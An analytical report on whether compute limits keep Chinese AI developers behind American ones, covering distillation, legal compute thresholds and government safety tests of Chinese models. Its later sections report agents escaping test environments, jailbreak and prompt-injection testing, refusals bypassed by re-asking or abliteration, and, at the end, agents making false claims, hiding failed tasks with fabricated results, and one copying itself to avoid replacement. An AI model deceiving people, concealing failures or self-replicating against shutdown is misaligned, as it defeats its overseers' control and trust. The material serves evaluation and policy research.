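National compute totals overstate a Chinese developer's disadvantage in any one training run. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, and a Chinese developer can concentrate what it has on one important model, though this leaves less for experiments and for serving customers. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls therefore affect the whole industry more than a single run. Chinese developers also have more compute than the official count of chips in China suggests, because they use smuggled chips and rent foreign ones, although IFP's 16-fold figure already includes rented chips.

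Repeating a discovery also takes less compute than making it. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and a follower can skip many of the ones that failed. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Followers also save money by waiting, since suppliers often sell training data and practice environments to the leaders first, then sell them widely months later at far lower prices. ChinaTalk calls the combined effect "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another.

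Epoch AI doubts that copying methods alone could make up for a tenfold compute gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and American developers read Chinese papers too. Epoch AI considers distillation the most compelling of the explanations it examined.

### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model, or "student", works through five steps with the stronger one, the "teacher":

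1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing faults in software, and prepares a large number of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers, along with any reasoning or sequence of actions it can see.
3. It discards bad answers where it can check them. With code, for instance, it can run tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, much as developers first train models to reproduce text from the internet.
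5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

The student model's developer mostly saves on trial and error, which the teacher model's developer has already done. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In an experiment with its own models, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

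Distillation saves less compute when a developer wants a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. IFP estimates that it removes about 6.5 of the 13 months of lag that China's compute gap would otherwise cause. Halving the lag in the formula is equivalent to reducing the compute gap from 16 times to its square root, 4, so IFP is in effect treating distillation as a fourfold increase in compute. The two estimates are therefore fairly close, although both rely on sparse evidence.

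ChinaTalk uses the same reasoning to estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them closely, but nobody has observed such a lag.

Distillation also works less well as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

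### The accusations and the Chinese response

Distillation is a standard technique with many legitimate uses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers distil their own models into smaller versions and that OpenAI sells tools for this. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard this as a violation of their terms of service, which makes it a breach of contract.

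On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these, mostly aimed at agents that write code. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that on 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors, mainly Chinese ones, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

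The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory on 8 September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. In the same month, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

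Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Others in China dispute the American position with arguments that leave open whether the companies did what the Americans say. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that by October China was arguing that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and evidence of American technological hegemony. A Fudan University commentary (2026) reads the Kratsios memo as an attempt to keep access to AI and the competitive order around it aligned with American interests.

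Some of the evidence from China supports the accusation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that people there were doing it or considering it. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass Claude.

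It seems very likely that some Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these developers' strategy, is harder to support. Message counts measure how much data a company collected, not how much its models improved, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs. The advisory lists Claude Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi models, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3, so it could probably have influenced only the last stage of K3's training.

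The effect of distillation may become clearer as American companies close off access. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, distillation probably mattered a great deal, but the United States restricted offshore chip rental at about the same time, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

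### Unreleased American models

All these lags are counted from a model's release date. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its release on 7 April. The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate, and Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume that they have nothing very good in private.

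The adjustment matters for Xu's argument because American developers often encounter new risks before they release a model. If the adjustment is roughly right, Chinese developers are eight or nine months behind the models the Americans are working with.

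## Which AI risks depend on compute

A lag of eight or nine months protects a developer only from risks that come from its own advanced models. Xu's argument also assumes that compute brings capability and that capability brings risk. There is good evidence that compute produces general capability, though with a wide margin of error. The link between capability and risk varies widely between dangers, and a developer with few chips can still create some of these dangers.

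### Why compute predicts capability

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a short word or part of one), and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Each token takes about six operations for every parameter in use, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many current models use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Developers can use extra compute to train a model with more parameters, which can store more, or to train it on more text. Both reduce the model's error fairly smoothly, and scores on a broad range of tests tend to rise as the error falls.

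Epoch AI tested how closely test scores track training compute. It fitted curves to models with known training compute, leaving models out in turn and estimating their compute from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V2 scored as if it had used almost five times its actual compute. So compute reliably separates very large models from small ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable if their compute differs by a factor of two or three.

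A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a developer. Lawmakers like these thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A threshold also exempts most small companies without any testing. This makes it a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

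### The thresholds in force

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The Act's recitals justify using training compute because it is one of the relevant approximations of capability. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its impact is equivalent, using criteria that include the number of registered users and the size of the training data.

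California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers only general-purpose models and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law applies to a company as soon as it begins a run of this size, but that most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill justifies the threshold on the grounds that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, combined the same threshold with a $100 million cost test, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California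 seems to have chosen its threshold at least partly to spare smaller companies, so the threshold is weak evidence that any particular danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The thresholds become outdated quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. California's Department of Technology reviews the scope of the state's law every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. An Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who the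 law covers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 across scenarios for 2030. Many of those models will be far from the frontier by then.

### Where Chinese models fall

Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that 33 models had already reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Four were Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Z.ai's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Pangu Ultra, from Xu's own company. GLM-4-Plus had the highest estimate of the four, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of California's threshold.

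The formula gives rough figures for newer models. DeepSeek (2026) states that its V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and SemiAnalysis lists more than 32 trillion training tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the EU threshold, and reinforcement learning could have pushed the total over it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It would reach the EU threshold with about 16 trillion tokens, half of what DeepSeek used, and California's with about 160 trillion. K3 is therefore very probably above the EU threshold and probably below California's.

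A model can be below both thresholds and still be about as capable as one above both. On the estimates in the previous section, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold and Grok 4 is well above California's, yet their capability scores are almost the same. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later, so better methods partly explain how it nearly matched Grok 4 with less compute, but the legal thresholds are the same regardless of when a model was released.

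European regulators already treat some Chinese developers as within their jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named them, and a request does not imply a breach. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

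China's binding rules have mostly classified AI by what a service does. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider needs a security assessment if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In Grace and Graylin's *Virtual Fireside*, Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab who used to run a large business in China, says China regulates its laboratories more tightly than the United States does in areas such as model registration, labels on synthetic content, ethics review and a coming framework for agents.

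Some less binding Chinese texts use compute to identify systems that need more oversight. The 2024 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a threshold, but gave no number. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published the same year proposed extra duties for foundation models above an officially set level of compute, parameters or use. The framework's 2025 edition graded risk by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and its scale of use, which is closer to grading by capability than by compute.

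### A capability gets cheaper every year

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training methods and data improve, so later developers need less compute for the same result. If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year, developers will need 5 × 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Falls below California's 10²⁶ after | Falls below the EU's 10²⁵ after |
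|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |

A threefold gain is close to the historical average. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 95% interval was five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

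Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, one of the changes, which lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers, matched the performance of a standard design while using 20% less training compute.

DeepSeek's numbers imply a faster rate. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company trained this model on 45 trillion tokens with at most 16 billion active parameters. By the formula, that took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the figure for V4-Pro, which was released five months earlier. Yet the company reports that the two base models are comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding. At that rate, training efficiency would improve more than sixfold in a year. But this estimate rests on one pair of models, tested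 by their own developer, and some of the gain may come from training data that stronger models produced.

The table could also overstate how much the compute needed for a capability will fall. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A developer with a tenth of the compute may therefore gain less than the average. The averages also describe general performance, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

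For the lag argument, the relevant case is a Chinese developer that can use only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the original requirement. Even without more chips, it could reach the capability after about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 15 months if it improves sixfold. This fits Astral Codex Ten's estimate that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years. The capability will be just as dangerous then, although the leader will have advanced further.

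### What training compute leaves out

Distillation can save especially large amounts of compute when a developer wants only a narrow skill. Epoch AI calculated that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, it reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold for graduate-level science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude for mathematics. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of its output, compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the savings may not carry over to skills such as practical laboratory work.

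A model can also use more compute at run time, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. This weakens the link between training compute and test scores so much that Epoch AI did not use scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open models had advanced quickly over two years by using more compute for reasoning, reinforcement learning and long agent tasks, while barely growing in size. Users can supply the run-time compute for an open-weight model, but that compute can be scarce. Moonshot ran short after K3's launch and had to pause new subscriptions.

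Risk also depends on the software around a model. Graylin says that systems coordinating a hundred or more small agents now score highest on offensive hacking benchmarks, above every individual frontier model. If so, someone could assemble a dangerous system from parts that each fall far below any threshold.

Small specialised models fall below the thresholds. Graylin's example is a drug-discovery model with well under 100 million parameters. In 2022 researchers changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and in six hours on a desktop computer it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were only predictions, and making the substances would take ingredients, equipment and skill that the model did not provide. SB 53 would not have covered the model at any amount of compute, because it was not general-purpose.

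Graylin goes further and argues that, if anything, smaller models are more dangerous, because small models are better for attack and large ones for defence. He bases this on more than 20 systems in use, which he rated by how dangerous they would be without safeguards and by how much risk they pose as deployed. This is a small, selected group, and some of his own evidence suggests the opposite, such as government tests in which the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as much as the leading American model on cyber benchmarks. His examples show convincingly that compute thresholds miss some dangerous systems, but they give little reason to think that a larger general-purpose model is safer than a smaller one.

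### Recursive self-improvement

Of the five risks, recursive self-improvement depends most on the developer's own compute. Experiments already take up most of the research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A company that handed research over to AI systems would need chips to run those systems and to test their ideas. Epoch AI expects leading companies will be able to run more of the best AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests this may already be happening.

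A Chinese project shows that a developer with little compute can apply self-improvement to an already trained model but has trouble applying it to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the project's attempt to apply it to a whole pre-training run. Self-improvement here is a loop in which a system proposes a change, runs it, measures the result and updates itself. The loop works well on an already trained model because a trial can take as little as 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and gives a score the team can check. A full pre-training run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, so most projects can do only one at full length. The result is also hard to measure, because the aim is a model that responds well to later training and no single score captures that.

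The team solved this by splitting the work into smaller loops, such as tracing a fault in the training software or improving a data filter. In about a month, agents helped the team diagnose five faults that spanned several parts of the system. The average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 at the same point in the main run, though the data and training recipe had also changed. The finished model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and the team trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU threshold.

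Chinese developers can therefore study and use weak forms of self-improvement now. But in this case the whole project improved, including its human researchers. A loop that needed few people and repeatedly produced stronger frontier models would probably require far more compute, so Xu reasonably expects American companies to face this danger first.

### Loss of control of agents

The risk of an agent escaping its limits depends partly on compute, because an agent needs enough ability to find a way out, and a more capable one can do more damage afterwards. But it also depends on the operator, who decides what the agent can reach, how closely to monitor it and how many copies to run at once. Graylin traces all of the summer's escapes, including Kimi K3's, to badly configured test environments. Those mistakes have little to do with chips, but they can't be the whole explanation, because a model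 too weak to exploit them would not have escaped.

The abilities involved also seem to need fairly little compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results on par with closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks, including long command-line tasks, although the model still trails on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. If those results hold up outside DeepSeek's own tests, a Chinese developer can already build agents capable of ordinary misbehaviour with less than half the compute of the EU threshold. The lag offers more protection against the hypothetical system that gathers resources and resists people over a long period, because such a system would need much more general ability.

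### Cyber misuse

The results that Graylin cites suggest that the most capable models have an advantage in finding unknown flaws, so a developer with less compute is less likely to be the first to build a model as good at this as Mythos. But attackers can use models from other countries. Someone could attack a Chinese power company with an American model however little compute Chinese developers have, which is the danger that Chen described. Attackers can also combine a weaker model with specialised hacking software and run it on their own machines, which avoids the logs and refusals of a commercial service. The lag argument therefore helps to predict which developer will first create a new cyber capability, but it is of very little use in predicting who will suffer from it.

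### Biological misuse

A general-purpose model could help an untrained person acquire the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. This help depends on compute, because larger models retain more facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) found that the smaller of its two models did well on code and mathematics but was far behind the larger one on knowledge. However, V4.1-Flash closed that gap within months, at least in DeepSeek's tests of general knowledge. The risk also depends on how willing a model is to help. Graylin acknowledges that government tests found Chinese models much more willing to answer sensitive biological questions.

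A shortage of compute gives a country almost no protection against the risks from specialised models that design proteins or other biological molecules. Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Graylin says that the most capable design tools are already public, with their weights, code and training data, and that the remaining safeguard is for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.

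### Spread through open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, its own supply of chips no longer limits what others do with the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 26 July 2026. A month later, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) announced in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their American company, Applied Compute, could retrain the whole model for customers. A malicious user could in principle use the same methods to remove the model's safeguards, and Moonshot could not withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

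Chinese developers are ahead in this respect. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Graylin. Their shortage of compute may have contributed to this lead, since DW reports that Chinese companies turned to "good enough" open models in response to American chip controls.

The lag argument is therefore strongest for recursive self-improvement and weakest for spread through open weights. The other three risks fall in between, because their most advanced forms depend on compute while the simpler ones mostly don't.

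The best objection to this ranking is that the danger of open release depends on the model's abilities, which compute limits. Millions of people can download a weak model without much harm, and if Chinese releases arrive seven months after comparable American models, defenders have had seven months to fix the flaws that models at that level can find. This is a good reason to expect open-weight risks to arrive later than they would if Chinese developers had more chips.

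But a delay helps only if people use it to fix vulnerabilities, which is much harder in biology than in software. An American company can also keep a dangerous model private or restrict who uses it. If a Chinese developer later releases an equally capable model openly, it will be the first that anyone can run without the developer's controls. Chinese developers may therefore be at the frontier for that risk, despite having less compute.

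## What safety tests of Chinese models show

Xu suggested that Chinese developers may not yet perceive frontier risks, but he left open whether their models lack those risks or nobody has measured them. Outside tests show that at least some of the risks are present. In 2026 British and American government testers found that the best Chinese models could carry out large parts of a simulated cyberattack, and researchers found that agents running on Chinese models made false claims and hid failures. But the Chinese models were well behind the leading American ones on the hardest cyber tasks, and the published evidence on dangers other than hacking is much more limited.

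### Cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against earlier closed American models.

The first part used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's internal tests in 2025, open models had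 trailed by six to ten months.

The second part tested whether a model could sustain a long attack on its own. In the main exercise, "The Last Ones", the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. V4-Pro therefore lagged by five months on short tasks but by more than seven on this long one. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep to a long plan.

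The institute's headline figure, a lag of four to seven months, comes from GLM-5.2's results in the two parts. The institute warned against using these tests to infer other capabilities or to predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 came out two months after that leap but only matched models from before it. The figure therefore gives the age of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched, and Z.ai could need more than four to seven months to match Mythos.

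The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published in May, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier across five fields, including cyber. To combine results from many benchmarks, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

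*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when the leading American models had the same ability as the Chinese one. V4 Pro scored 800 points on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. But a single ability score can hide differences between fields, so the lag in cyber abilities may be longer or shorter than eight months.

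CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, matching the results of the British short tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but found the model less reliable than its American equivalents. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of Irregular's long attack scenarios but never finished one.

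Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. The British and American government institutes tested K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that those models scored 76% on average.

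| Tester | Chinese model | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | These were 4 months older |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | This was 5 months older |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32%, estimated from a subset | Opus 4.6 46%, GPT-5.5 71% |
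| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39% | Opus 4.8 48%, GPT-5.5 71% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21% | Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32% | GLM-5.2 24%, most capable US models 76% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", 32 steps | Step 17 on average | GLM-5.2 step 11, most capable US models step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. But an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate were one in ten and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate. A real company might also notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The institutes concluded that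 K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on cyber ones. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data for a model trained on Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible for K3, but GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall, level with GPT-5.2, but by only four months on cyber, level with Opus 4.6.

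There is some reason to be wary of CAISI's comparisons, because the department it belongs to uses them politically. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, a statement from its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcoming it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI". But the British results for GLM-5.2 are close to CAISI's, and Chinese officials seem to accept that Chinese models lag. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* reports that a foreign diplomat told Reuters the Cyberspace Administration of China had put K3 three to six months behind its leading American rivals.

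For hacking, the tests support a version of the lag argument in which the risk is smaller but already present. No Chinese model tested could do what the best American models do about half the time on ExploitBench. The lag is short, though, and K3 is already capable enough to endanger a poorly protected organisation.

### Safeguards and misuse

A less capable model can be more dangerous in practice if it is more willing to help. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests CAISI gave it, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

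GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and tested the American ones with their developers' usual filters on. Z.ai's own service may behave differently, but CAISI's set-up fairly tests what someone gets by downloading the weights.

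Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tried to hijack it while it worked as an agent. CAISI hid instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries, but none of the publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also withstood CAISI's own tailored attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American closed models.

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore, compares Chinese and American models on an index of risk. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an earlier set of its results, the highest index scores rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Scores for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early, then declined in at least some areas. Since GPT and Claude models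 were among the most capable, safeguards evidently lower a model's score. This counts against the lag argument, which assumes that risk rises with capability and so reaches the leading developers first.

More recent results are less encouraging. Posts listed on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. They also report that by August the risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change in method may explain some of the August increase.

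Better safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because users can remove its refusals with techniques such as abliteration. UK AISI therefore describes the release of a highly cyber-capable open model as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Chinese models' low cost adds to the problem. The institute estimated that a full run at the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

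However, these tests measure what the models could do, and none documents a real attack carried out with a Chinese open-weight model. Investigators would also have trouble documenting one, because a model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no logs with the developer. In the best-known real cyber incident involving a Chinese model, the victim, Hugging Face, used GLM-5.2 for analysis after July's intrusion. The permissiveness that government testers criticised was an advantage in that case, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the analysis, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

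Concordia AI's posts mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and curbs on offensive cyber use of Kimi in October. These measures suggest that the developers now consider the risk real.

### Deception and loss of control

At the end of September Reuters published the broadest review of misbehaviour by agents running on Chinese models. According to The Straits Times, Reuters journalists examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against limits. They found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded a shutdown.

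In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for simulated contracts. Each agent was told what its product could do and what the customer required before it bid. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with each of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had learned from earlier rounds, presumably on another measure, since none of these three figures could rise by 20 points. The American models tested gave similar results.

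Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents built on both Chinese and American models often hid the problem by guessing, substituting sources, simulating results or fabricating files. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

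A third experiment, at Fudan University in March 2025, used Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 Alibaba model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. An agent running on it learned that it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment, although nobody had told it to. This suggests that an agent doesn't need a frontier model to attempt self-replication, though it would probably need a much better model to survive for long outside a laboratory.

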